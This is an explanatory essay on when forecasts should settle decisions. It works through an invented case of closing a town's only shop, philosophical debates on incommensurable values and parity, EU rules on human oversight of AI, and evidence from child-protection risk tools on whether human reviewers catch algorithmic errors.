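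Narrowing is more likely if many companies use the same forecaster. Suppose three supermarkets each have a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting the festival sweets. If they decide independently, all three will reject them only 12.5% of the time (0.5³), so customers will usually find the sweets somewhere. If all three use the same simulation with the same threshold, the chance that they all reject the sweets rises to 50%. Each forecast is no less accurate than before, so no supermarket would notice the change from its own records.

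## Closing a town's only shop: the moral questions a forecast leaves open

A supermarket that drops a festival product because of a bad forecast can correct its mistake with better data. Other decisions, like the one in the following invented case, stay difficult even when nobody doubts the forecast.

A supermarket chain owns the only shop in a town of 4,000 people. Its model gives the shop an 85% chance of losing money over the next three years, with an expected loss of £600,000. Residents use the shop as a meeting place. Many of them speak a minority language, and they have few other places outside their homes to use it. Five years ago, when a rival closed its shop in the town, the chain publicly promised to stay for ten years. The residents then gave up their plan to open a co-operative. Should the chain close the shop?

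The 85% is the probability that the shop will lose money, and the £600,000 is the expected loss. Both would be right if, for example, the shop had an 85% chance of losing £750,000 and a 15% chance of making £250,000, since 0.85 × 750,000 − 0.15 × 250,000 = 600,000. The expected loss is £50 a year per resident. For simplicity, we assume that closing the shop costs the chain nothing.

### The argument for deciding by forecast

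A manager who wants to follow the model could argue as follows:

1. Only outcomes matter.
2. The chain can forecast all the outcomes that matter.
3. It can measure them all on one scale, such as money.
4. So the best forecast settles the decision.

This argument has attractions. It applies the same rule to every town, so a shop doesn't survive just because its customers are good at campaigning or a director grew up nearby. It also recognises that the £600,000 could be used elsewhere, such as to keep two shops open in other towns. If the chain keeps this shop open out of sentiment, people in those towns may lose theirs, and nobody at head office will connect the two decisions.

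But the conclusion follows only if "the best forecast" covers everything that matters, and the chain's model forecasts only profit. Someone who accepts all three premises still has no reason to close the shop until the chain also forecasts the effects on the town. The manager could avoid this objection by saying that a company should care only about profit. That is a moral view about what companies owe other people, and she would have to defend it, because the model didn't produce it. Even people who hold this view usually expect companies to keep their agreements.

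### Promises, rights and who bears the loss

The promise is the clearest problem for the first premise. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter can reply that broken promises have bad outcomes. Residents will trust the chain less, other towns will hear about it, and the chain can estimate the lost sales. But suppose the chain is about to leave the region, so losing trust there would barely affect its sales. Most people would probably think the promise still counted, since the residents relied on it when they gave up their co-operative. The manager could add that every broken promise weakens the general practice of promising, but one closed shop would hardly weaken it enough to explain how much this promise seems to matter.

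The forecast can still affect what the promise requires. If the chain promised to stay "as long as the shop is viable", the 85% is direct evidence about whether the promise still applies. If it promised ten years without conditions, it took on the risk of losses, because the residents didn't need a promise that the chain would stay while it was making money. A loss large enough to bankrupt the chain might excuse breaking the promise, but £600,000 is unlikely to bankrupt it.

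The residents can also release the chain from its promise. They might agree to an early closure if the chain gave them the building and £200,000 to start their co-operative. The chain would have to ask them, and a more accurate model would not replace their consent.

Rights are less helpful to the town. They limit what a company may do, even when ignoring them would do more good overall. For example, the shop's staff may have a right to notice and redundancy pay, which the chain can't withhold even if the money would do more good elsewhere. But residents probably have no right to make a private company run a shop at a loss.

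The third question is who bears the loss. Suppose closing the shop would cost each of the 3,600 residents with cars £20 a year in fuel, and each of the 400 without cars £250 in bus fares and delivery charges. The chain would save an average of £200,000 a year.

| How to count the losses | Residents with cars | Residents without cars | All residents | Chain's saving minus residents' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
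| Every pound counts the same | £72,000 | £100,000 | £172,000 | £28,000 |
| A pound lost by someone without a car counts double | £72,000 | £200,000 | £272,000 | −£72,000 |

Both rows use the same forecast, but the first favours closing the shop and the second favours keeping it open. Someone who cares only about outcomes can accept the second row, because she can count a loss as worse when it falls on people who find it harder to bear. Fair distribution is therefore a weaker objection to the first premise than the promise is, although someone still has to choose the weights.

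### Effects the model leaves out

The second premise is that the chain can forecast everything that matters. Its tills record only what people buy, so its model has no data on the widower whose only conversation that day is in the shop, or on how often teenagers use the minority language outside school. Closing the shop might also affect the language over twenty years, but the forecast covers only three.

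The chain could forecast more outcomes by comparing towns that lost their last shop with similar towns that kept one, and measuring loneliness, language use and how many people moved away. Some effects seem impossible to measure only because nobody has paid to measure them. But the comparison would take years, and towns that lost their shops may already have been in decline, so the closures may not explain the differences.

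Past decisions can also make a model's predictions misleading. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital, because hospitals had often put them in intensive care, where they got better treatment. Giving them less care because of their low predicted risk would have been dangerous. Similarly, if the chain has always delivered late to its remote shops, its model may predict that remote shops will lose money without showing that better deliveries would help.

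Announcing the forecast could also make it partly self-fulfilling, because residents who hear about it may start shopping elsewhere. Suppose the shop sells £3 million of goods a year, keeps 20% of that after paying its suppliers, and costs £800,000 a year to run, which gives the expected loss of £200,000 a year. If sales then fell by 10%, the three-year loss would rise from £600,000 to £780,000.

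Residents might instead decide to save the shop. A 10% rise in sales would reduce the loss to £420,000. The shop would break even if residents spent an average of £1,000 a year there instead of £750, or about £5 more a week. Many might be unable or unwilling to do this, but the chain could ask them before deciding.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that some policy problems require only a prediction, as when someone decides whether to take an umbrella. Taking the umbrella doesn't affect the chance of rain. Wang and colleagues reply that few real problems are like this, and that they found none in their own analysis. Closing a shop could change the whole town, but some everyday business decisions are closer to the umbrella example. The number of loaves a shop bakes tonight, for instance, has little effect on how many people will want bread tomorrow.

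### Statistical rules against expert judgement

The chain still has good reason to trust a well-tested model over its managers' hunches about whether the shop will lose money. Researchers have compared statistical rules with expert judgement for about a century, and the rules have usually done at least as well. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews this record and the work of Paul Meehl, the American psychologist whose 1954 book made it famous.

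In an early example from the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois on 21 factors, such as their age and whether they had held a job, giving one point for each favourable factor. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

Recht also cites two later reviews. In 2000, Grove and colleagues examined 136 predictions. Mechanical rules were better than experts by at least about five percentage points in 46%, the two were roughly equal in 48%, and experts were clearly better in less than 6%. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 predictions. Statistical methods did better in 52%, the two performed similarly in 38%, and experts did better in 10%.

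Experts often object that they can spot exceptions. Meehl gave the example of a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%. Meehl accepted this, but wanted to check how often experts are right when they say a case is an exception.

Suppose the chain's model cannot distinguish between 100 of its shops, and 85 of them will lose money. A rule that predicts a loss for every shop will be right 85 times. A regional manager thinks 15 of the shops are exceptions, but only five of those make a profit. She is right about those five and 75 of the other 85 shops, or 80 in total. To beat the rule, she has to be right about more than half of her exceptions. She might manage this if she names only shops where she knows something specific, such as that a large employer is about to open nearby.

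Recht explains why statistics tend to win this contest. Suppose a fraction q of shops with the same data will lose money, and a forecaster gives each of them the same probability p of a loss. One common measure of error, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and what happened, counting a loss as 1 and a profit as 0. The average error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

This is smallest when p = q, so the best forecast is the actual rate of losses in the group. The obvious way to estimate that rate is from past cases. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of measure determines which method is best.

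Recht concludes that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition", which goes a little too far. The mathematics shows that nobody can beat the best rule for a given set of data, but not that a particular company has found that rule. He also warns that the rules can quickly become out of date as people and conditions change. The reviews are needed to show that the imperfect rules used in practice usually match or beat experts.

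Meehl asked only whether an expert or a rule, given the same data, was more accurate on average at problems with a few possible outcomes. Predicting whether this shop will lose money is such a problem, but no later event would show whether the chain should keep its promise. Meehl thought that open-ended questions still required experts. His evidence therefore supports part of the second premise, but it has no bearing on whether only outcomes matter or whether they can be measured on one scale.

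### Putting a price on the town's losses

The third premise is that the chain can measure every outcome on one scale. A manager doesn't always need a scale to make a good decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out that people can correctly judge one thing better than another without being able to measure how much better it is. But when outcomes are uncertain, knowing which is better is often not enough. To weigh an 85% chance of one result against a 15% chance of another, the manager needs to know roughly how good or bad each would be.

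One approach is to ask residents how much they would pay to keep the shop. If their answers averaged more than £50 a year, the shop would be worth more to them than it costs the chain. Asking them would be a big improvement on ignoring the town. But £50 is a lot for a poor pensioner, so her answer would depend partly on what she can afford. Some residents might also refuse to put a price on their language.

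The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that refusals of this kind could be reasonable. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Raz used the term to mean "incomparable", while other philosophers use it only for things that lack a common unit of measurement.

Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, sets out Raz's argument about friendship and money. Most people would refuse to give up a friend for money and would be insulted by the offer. Raz thought these reactions were part of what it means to be a friend, and that they must express a belief about what friendship is worth. That belief can't be that friendship is worth less than money or the same. Raz argued that it can't be that friendship is worth more either, because then people should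 be happy to buy a friend if the price were low enough. He concluded that friends must believe friendship "is simply not comparable to money or other commodities".

But Raz also noticed that people who would never sell a friendship often move away from their friends for a better-paid job. He thought this could be acceptable because companionship is "but one ingredient in a complex pattern of life". This makes his argument less useful to the town than it first seems. Residents would be right to feel insulted if the chain offered them £150 each to stop speaking their language, but closing a shop because it loses money is more like moving away for a job. Raz accepted that some choices of this kind show a lack of loyalty, and breaking a promise to save a fairly small sum might be one of them.

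Chang, a philosopher who writes about hard choices, rejects Raz's conclusion. She argues that a good friend can believe that friendship is worth more than a dollar, and probably should. It would also be odd if someone's philosophical view about comparison determined whether she had ever had a friend. The dollar example is convincing. Anyone who cares about the town's language can say that it matters more than £1, so culture and money can sometimes be compared, though it may not be possible to rank them in every case.

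### Options that are "on a par"

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Her examples of hard comparisons include weighing a duty to keep promises against a requirement to avoid causing unnecessary pain, and choosing between careers.

The first part of her case is the small-improvement argument, which Raz and others had used before her. Suppose someone is choosing between careers in law and philosophy, and neither is better for them. If the two careers were exactly equal, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would make law the better choice. But the extra $1,000 doesn't seem to make law better, so the two careers were not equal.

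One objection is that one career may be better and she just doesn't know which. Chang replies with an example in which ignorance is less plausible. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the first, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about her own taste she could be missing.

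Chang's second step, the chaining argument, is meant to show that such options are still comparable. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative, and they were not equally creative. Now imagine a long series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, who is very bad, with each sculptor slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so we can compare those two. Chang thinks one slight difference can't make a comparison impossible. If so, we can go back up the series one sculptor at a time and still compare Mozart with Michelangelo.

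Both steps apply to the shop. Suppose managers and residents discuss the case thoroughly and conclude that keeping the shop is neither better nor worse than closing it and spending the £600,000 on two shops elsewhere. If the options were exactly equal, a new forecast of a £599,000 loss would make keeping the shop the better option, but £1,000 seems too little to do that. The options still seem comparable, because closing would clearly be better if only three people used the shop, and adding one customer at a time shouldn't suddenly make the comparison impossible.

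The chaining argument is controversial because it resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains eventually does. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's reasoning similarly depends on the vagueness of "comparable". *Parity and Comparability* also questions this part of her case.

The chain doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the small-improvement argument is enough to cast doubt on the third premise. If the model gives each option a single number, either one number is higher or the two are equal. The model therefore can't represent two options when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good.

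Each option could instead be given a range of values. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, considers a rule proposed by the philosopher Joshua Gert, under which one option is better than another only if its whole range is higher. Suppose keeping the shop is worth between 40 and 60 points and closing it is worth between 45 and 55. The ranges overlap, so neither option is better, as intended. But keeping the shop with a loss that is £1,000 smaller might be worth between 40.1 and 60.1. That range overlaps with 40 to 60, so the rule absurdly implies that a smaller loss is no better than a larger one. Chang rejects Gert's version and doubts that any reasonable model with ranges can represent parity.

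If two options are on a par, Chang thinks it is roughly right to say that a person may rationally choose either. In an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she said that forcing a ranking on such options distorts their value. She wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and present them to people, who can then commit to one option. Goodman (2021) likewise argues that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. The shop's chain has arguably made its commitment already. Even if staying and leaving were once on a par, its promise is now a reason to stay.

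An economist could reply that the chain has to decide anyway, and that its decision will imply a price for what the town would lose. If it closes the shop, it acts as if those losses were worth less than £600,000. In work on discrimination, Kleinberg and colleagues have argued that algorithms can make such trade-offs explicit because someone has to specify what the algorithm should aim for. Suppose the chain loses £150 per resident to keep one shop open but closes another to save £40 per resident. With a written rule, managers would have to explain the difference. They might be protecting a shop because a director has a holiday home in the town, or they might have a good reason, such as a promise to the residents.

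Managers should write down their trade-offs, and the chain's model could help them do so. But a written figure only records how much weight they decided to give the town. It doesn't prove that the weight was right, or that a correct figure existed before they chose one. The managers would have created the single scale themselves, and residents could reasonably ask for a say in it.

### *Against Predictive Optimization*

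Wang and colleagues go further and think that decisions made through what they call "predictive optimization" should count as illegitimate unless those responsible can justify them. Predictive optimization uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. For example, a court might set bail according to a defendant's predicted chance of committing another crime.

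Wang and colleagues' main claim is that these systems don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples and studied eight with serious consequences, including systems for hiring, lending and child protection. They tested each of the eight against seven objections and found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases.

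| Objection | Example from Wang and colleagues | Does it apply to the shop? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail can make reoffending more likely | Yes. The model doesn't show what would happen if the chain changed how it runs the shop |
| The target variable differs from what people care about | Healthcare costs stand in for healthcare needs | Yes. Profit doesn't measure what the shop is worth to the town |
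| The training data don't match the place where people use the model | Some courts used a risk tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data | Possibly. Few of the chain's other shops may be the only one in town |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A simple model with two facts about each defendant nearly matched one with 137 | Partly. A town's total spending is probably easier to predict than one person's behaviour |
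| Errors differ between groups | Groups with different reoffending rates can't have equal false alarm rates if the forecasts are calibrated | Possibly. The model may be less accurate for minority-language towns |
| People can't easily contest the decision | Defendants can't correct the information that a risk tool uses | Partly. Residents can campaign but may not see the model |
| People change their behaviour to influence the prediction | Job applicants fill their CVs with keywords | Slightly. Residents could shop more until the chain makes its decision |

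Closing the shop falls outside Wang and colleagues' definition because the decision is about a place, not an individual. For the same reason, they exclude software used to choose which areas police patrol. But the first two objections, which are the most important here, don't depend on this distinction.

Wang and colleagues also accept that some predictive systems do little harm, such as one that chooses who sees a travel advertisement. They give private companies more freedom than governments, but call for more scrutiny when the consequences are severe or people have little choice. A company can close one of five supermarkets on a street without much explanation. It is reasonable to expect more from a company that owns a town's only shop, because it has more power over its customers.

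Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems because the consequences were serious, and much of their evidence is partial or comes from similar systems, so it can't show that most predictive systems are worse than the alternatives. Going by Meehl's record, the alternative may be an expert who predicts less accurately and is no easier to challenge. Wang and colleagues agree that a flawed system may be legitimate if every available alternative would cause serious harm.

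As one alternative, they suggest using clear categories instead of individual predictions, or combining the two. The chain could publish a rule that it will not close the last shop in any town until the shop has lost money for three years and residents have had six months to propose another plan. It could then use the forecast to warn the town early, but not to decide whether to close the shop. The rule would cost the chain money in towns where no plan could work.

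### Which decisions suit prediction alone

The decision whether to close the shop has most of the features in the first list below, and a shop's daily bread order has most of those in the second. Each list starts with the most important features.

A decision is unsuitable for prediction alone when:

- someone has a promise or a right that a better total result would not cancel
- the forecast leaves out an outcome that matters a great deal, such as the future of a language
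- the options differ so much in kind that a slightly better forecast for one would not make it the better choice
- the losses fall mainly on people who are badly off or have nowhere else to go
- announcing the forecast, or acting on it, could change the outcome
- the decision is hard to reverse.

A decision is suitable for prediction alone when:

- the people responsible have already agreed, with good reason, on what they want and how bad each kind of mistake would be
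- nobody has a special claim that the decision could violate
- the target variable is very close to what they care about
- the decision has little effect on the event they are predicting
- they soon find out what happened, and can use many similar cases to check the forecasts
- mistakes are small and easy to correct.

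## Human review of forecasts: legal duties and evidence from child protection

When a decision shouldn't rest on a forecast alone, an obvious safeguard is to have a person approve it. This doesn't help if the reviewer always agrees with the forecast, and it does harm if they override it at random. European law regulates human review of many decisions about people, such as hiring. Some of the best evidence on whether review works comes from American child protection, where staff who could see a risk score and overrule it caught many of its errors. Judges and police officers have mostly done worse when given similar freedom.

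### The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, concern systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them in use. Under the article's text, reproduced by activemind.legal, overseers must be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, which the text calls automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

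People can know about a bias and still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen, for example, but can't stop an employer from giving reviewers ten seconds per case. According to *EU AI Act Human Oversight*, Article 26(2) requires the employer to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. The list leaves out adequate time and freedom from penalties for disagreeing, though a regulator could perhaps treat both as part of authority and support.

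These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore start using CV-ranking software in November 2027 and keep using it for years without these duties, as long as its design didn't change significantly.

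The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure that people using AI on their behalf knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

Most forecasts in a business are outside the high-risk category. The high-risk list reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes software for recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to someone's behaviour or traits, and monitoring performance. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that meaningfully shapes access to jobs is high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* adds that human involvement affects the classification only as evidence that the software performs a minor task, such as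 a narrow procedural or preparatory one.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a narrower rule that already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

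The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves much the same gap as the word "alone" in Medicare's rules on forecasts of recovery time. A lender could employ someone to click "approve" on every automated refusal and argue that a person had decided. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, quotes guidance from the British data protection regulator that Article 22 still applies to a decision that a human has merely "rubber-stamped". But rubber-stamping can be hard for an outsider to prove.

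In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap. A bank had refused a loan to a German woman after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit-rating agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the general method but not the weight of each factor, and argued that its clients made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Without this ruling, the woman could have had no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank might not have known how the score worked.

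The judgment was about credit, but its reasoning probably also applies to a company that scores job applicants for employers. The court did not decide how much independent thought an employer must add before it no longer counts as drawing strongly on the score. The table shows how the two laws probably apply to some common uses of forecasts.

| Use of a forecast | AI Act, Article 14 (once it applies) | GDPR, Article 22 |
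|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | Yes, if the employer follows the ranking with no real human decision |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes | Yes, if the lender draws strongly on the score |
| Setting shifts from expected customer numbers | Uncertain | Usually not, if a manager really decides the schedule |
| Ordering bread or choosing which film to make | No | No |
| Closing a town's only shop | No | No |

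Lewis Silkin's *AI recruitment*, written before the draft guidelines, called the position of shift scheduling uncertain. The decision in the last row affects 4,000 residents at once, but neither law requires human review of it, because both laws are mainly about decisions that affect identifiable people.

### How the Allegheny tool produces its score

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone phones to report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, staff must decide whether to send an investigator. The county can't investigate every family, and an unnecessary investigation can frighten parents and children, but a child can die if staff miss a case.

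De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how the first version worked. Its developers trained two models on the county's records from 2010 to 2014. One estimated the probability that the county would place a child in foster care, and the other the probability that someone would report the child again. Both used records of everyone named in the report, including their past contact with child protection, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health services. The software converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each one covering a twentieth of cases. It then showed staff only the highest score that either model gave any child in the family.

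Suppose a family has two children. Their foster care scores are 12 and 9, and their scores for another report are 15 and 7. Staff see the highest of the four scores, 15. If the first child's foster care score were 18 or more, staff would also see the label "mandatory screen-in" and would need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

Taking the highest score makes high scores more common. A single score is 20 in 5% of cases. If the family's four scores were unrelated, at least one of them would be 20 about 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Siblings' scores tend to be similar, so the real figure is lower. Even so, a family with a displayed score of 20 isn't necessarily among the riskiest 5%.

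The target variable is also easy to misread. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Another county page describes it as the likelihood of later foster care placement, which is only a proxy for harm. Some children suffer harm that nobody discovers, and placements depend partly on how readily officials remove children. The forecast can also be partly self-fulfilling, because a high score makes an investigation more likely and an investigation can lead to a placement.

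### What staff did when the score was wrong

After the launch, the county discovered a software fault that made some database searches wrongly return zeros, so a parent with a long record could appear to have none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the decisions staff had made. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and those linked to open investigations, which left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, some from before the tool's launch.

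| Reports after the launch | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports with the "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Reports with the "mandatory" label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | about 30% |

The staff used more than the score to decide. When a score of 11 to 15 was too low, they were about twice as likely to investigate as when it was right or too high. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that score range. Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except in the highest range. They also investigated 57% of the families with a mistaken "mandatory" label, although they may have had other reasons to worry about many of those families.

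They did not ignore the tool either. The share of reports they investigated stayed at around 45% after the launch, but among families whose correct score would have been high enough for the "mandatory" label, the share rose from 58% to 71%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff caught errors because they could still hear the allegation and look up the original records, which showed the history that the software had missed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might be less likely to check. The study can't test these explanations because it examined past events, not a planned experiment. The fault was also relatively easy to catch, since a long record beside a low score gives a reviewer an obvious reason for doubt. Nothing in one family's file would reveal that the model was using a poor proxy.

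### Racial disparities and later versions of the tool

Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied four years of decisions in Allegheny and interviewed staff. If staff had followed the tool alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. In the decisions staff actually made, the gap was 9 points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) also cites research in which workers reduced the tool's racial bias by overriding it.

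A smaller gap isn't necessarily a better result, because staff could have reduced it by leaving some Black children in danger or by investigating white families without good reason. The comparison also doesn't show how the tool changed the disparities that existed before 2016. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at that change and found only a slight fall in the rate for Black children and a slight rise for white children.

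Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) summarises an independent evaluation by Stanford University. The county cites the evaluation's findings as one reason for introducing a second version in December 2018, with a new algorithm, different data and revised policies. De-Arteaga and colleagues' results therefore apply to a version that the county no longer uses. In October 2026 the county's website still described the tool as in use and as a support for professional judgement. *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, a campaign site, lists Associated Press articles reporting that the tool faced scrutiny from the US Justice Department and might flag parents with disabilities. A reviewer who looks at one family at a time would have trouble noticing such a pattern. The scrutiny is not a finding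 that the county broke the law.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county. They randomly chose which families' scores staff could see, in a trial of 4,681 children that ran for 17 months from November 2020. Families kept their original assignment if they were reported again, so staff never saw scores for the comparison group during the trial, except for a few families whose membership changed.

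Teams of about five people made the decisions. They read the allegation aloud, opened the score if it was available, and talked until they all agreed. The score ran from 1 to 20 and summarised the family's past records, but didn't use the new allegation. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance that the county would remove the child within two years, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. Staff could see these percentages but seem to have discussed only the score, which makes the difference between 15 and 20 look much smaller than it is.

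Grimon and Mills measured harm with an index built from hospital records, which combined six kinds of visit associated with abuse or neglect. The tool's developers did not have these records.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of harm | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury-related visits per child | 0.17 | −0.03 (21%) | 0.068 |
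| Urgent visits per child | 0.54 | −0.07 (13%) | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (60%) | 0.004 |

Visits of all six kinds fell, but none of the individual falls was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance, but not the way they combined them or the comparison of the worst 1%. The trial is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that the score helped. It was also part of a research programme led by people who had developed such tools.

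Surprisingly, staff didn't investigate more families or shift their investigations towards high scores. They seem to have become better at recognising danger in other ways. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Teams with a score also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often in their notes. Perhaps they spent less time piecing together the family's history and more on the new allegation. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where staff expressed uncertainty in their notes.

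The law didn't allow Grimon and Mills to test replacing staff with the algorithm, so they estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children it would have passed over would have been no worse off without the investigations staff had ordered. Under realistic assumptions, staff with the score still did slightly better than the algorithm alone, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The case for keeping staff was stronger on fairness. The algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without the score, with no sign that this would have protected those children better.

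People made the decisions in both groups of the trial, so it tested the effect of giving them a forecast rather than the effect of adding human review to a forecast. The trial therefore supports giving professionals a score more directly than it supports human review as a safeguard.

In Colorado, the tool may have corrected a human racial bias, whereas Cheng's results showed people in Allegheny correcting the tool's bias. Without the tool, Black children in Colorado with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. With it, the gap almost disappeared. But the Colorado study included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

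### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green, of the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches assume, against most of the evidence, that people can correct algorithms.

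Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the real rate. American judges often overrode risk scores to keep defendants in jail, and did so more harshly for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Explanations didn't solve the problem, because they could make people trust wrong answers more. In experiments, automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the machine.

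A score can also influence a reviewer who doesn't agree with it. In simulated court decisions, seeing a risk score made people give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A forecast may likewise change what a manager thinks the decision is about, so she may not be able to use it only for prediction and judge values separately.

Green's second argument is that oversight rules make bad systems look safe and shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the main responsibility lay with the people who chose to use the system.

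He also criticises a 2016 judgment in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentences unless it changes some of them. He is right about the court's reasoning, but this isn't an argument against human review in general. A score can change many decisions while people can still reject it in others, as happened in Allegheny.

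The child-protection studies show that people can sometimes correct an algorithm. Green cites the Allegheny result as an exception and leaves open whether better design could produce more exceptions. The Colorado trial came later and is stronger evidence than most of what he had. But a law that requires review everywhere will also cover workplaces more like the courts or the London police, and a company can comply without checking whether its reviewers catch errors. Green wants organisations to produce evidence that their form of review works before they rely on it. This is reasonable, and an organisation with a good system of review should be able to do it.

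His argument about blame applies even when reviewers are competent. naviHealth could point to the physicians who signed every denial, although the physicians hadn't set the staff's length-of-stay target.

### Conditions for useful review

Experiments have tested how penalties and time pressure affect reviewers, though mostly in laboratories or in other kinds of work. The importance of extra information and feedback is largely inferred from comparing cases where review worked with cases where it didn't.

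Reviewers probably need information that the model lacks. In both child-protection systems, staff knew details of the new allegation that the score didn't include. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people with experience of medicine, law, journalism or public services, and found a similar belief that professional experience can supply context missing from a model. A recruiter who sees only the CV that the software analysed has no extra information, but might get some by phoning the applicant. However, no trial in child protection has measured how much extra information matters by giving it to only some reviewers.

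Forming an opinion before seeing the forecast may also help. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved their use of an algorithm. The Colorado teams did something similar by hearing the whole allegation first, but because every team did so, the trial can't show whether the order mattered.

Reviewers need time to check a forecast. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies, many of pilots or medical staff, that link over-reliance to time pressure and complex tasks. The Colorado teams spent 15 minutes or more on about a quarter of reports, and the score helped most in those cases. Those were also the difficult cases, so the longer discussion may not have caused the benefit. A manager who approves 200 automated rejections in an hour has an average of 18 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read an application.

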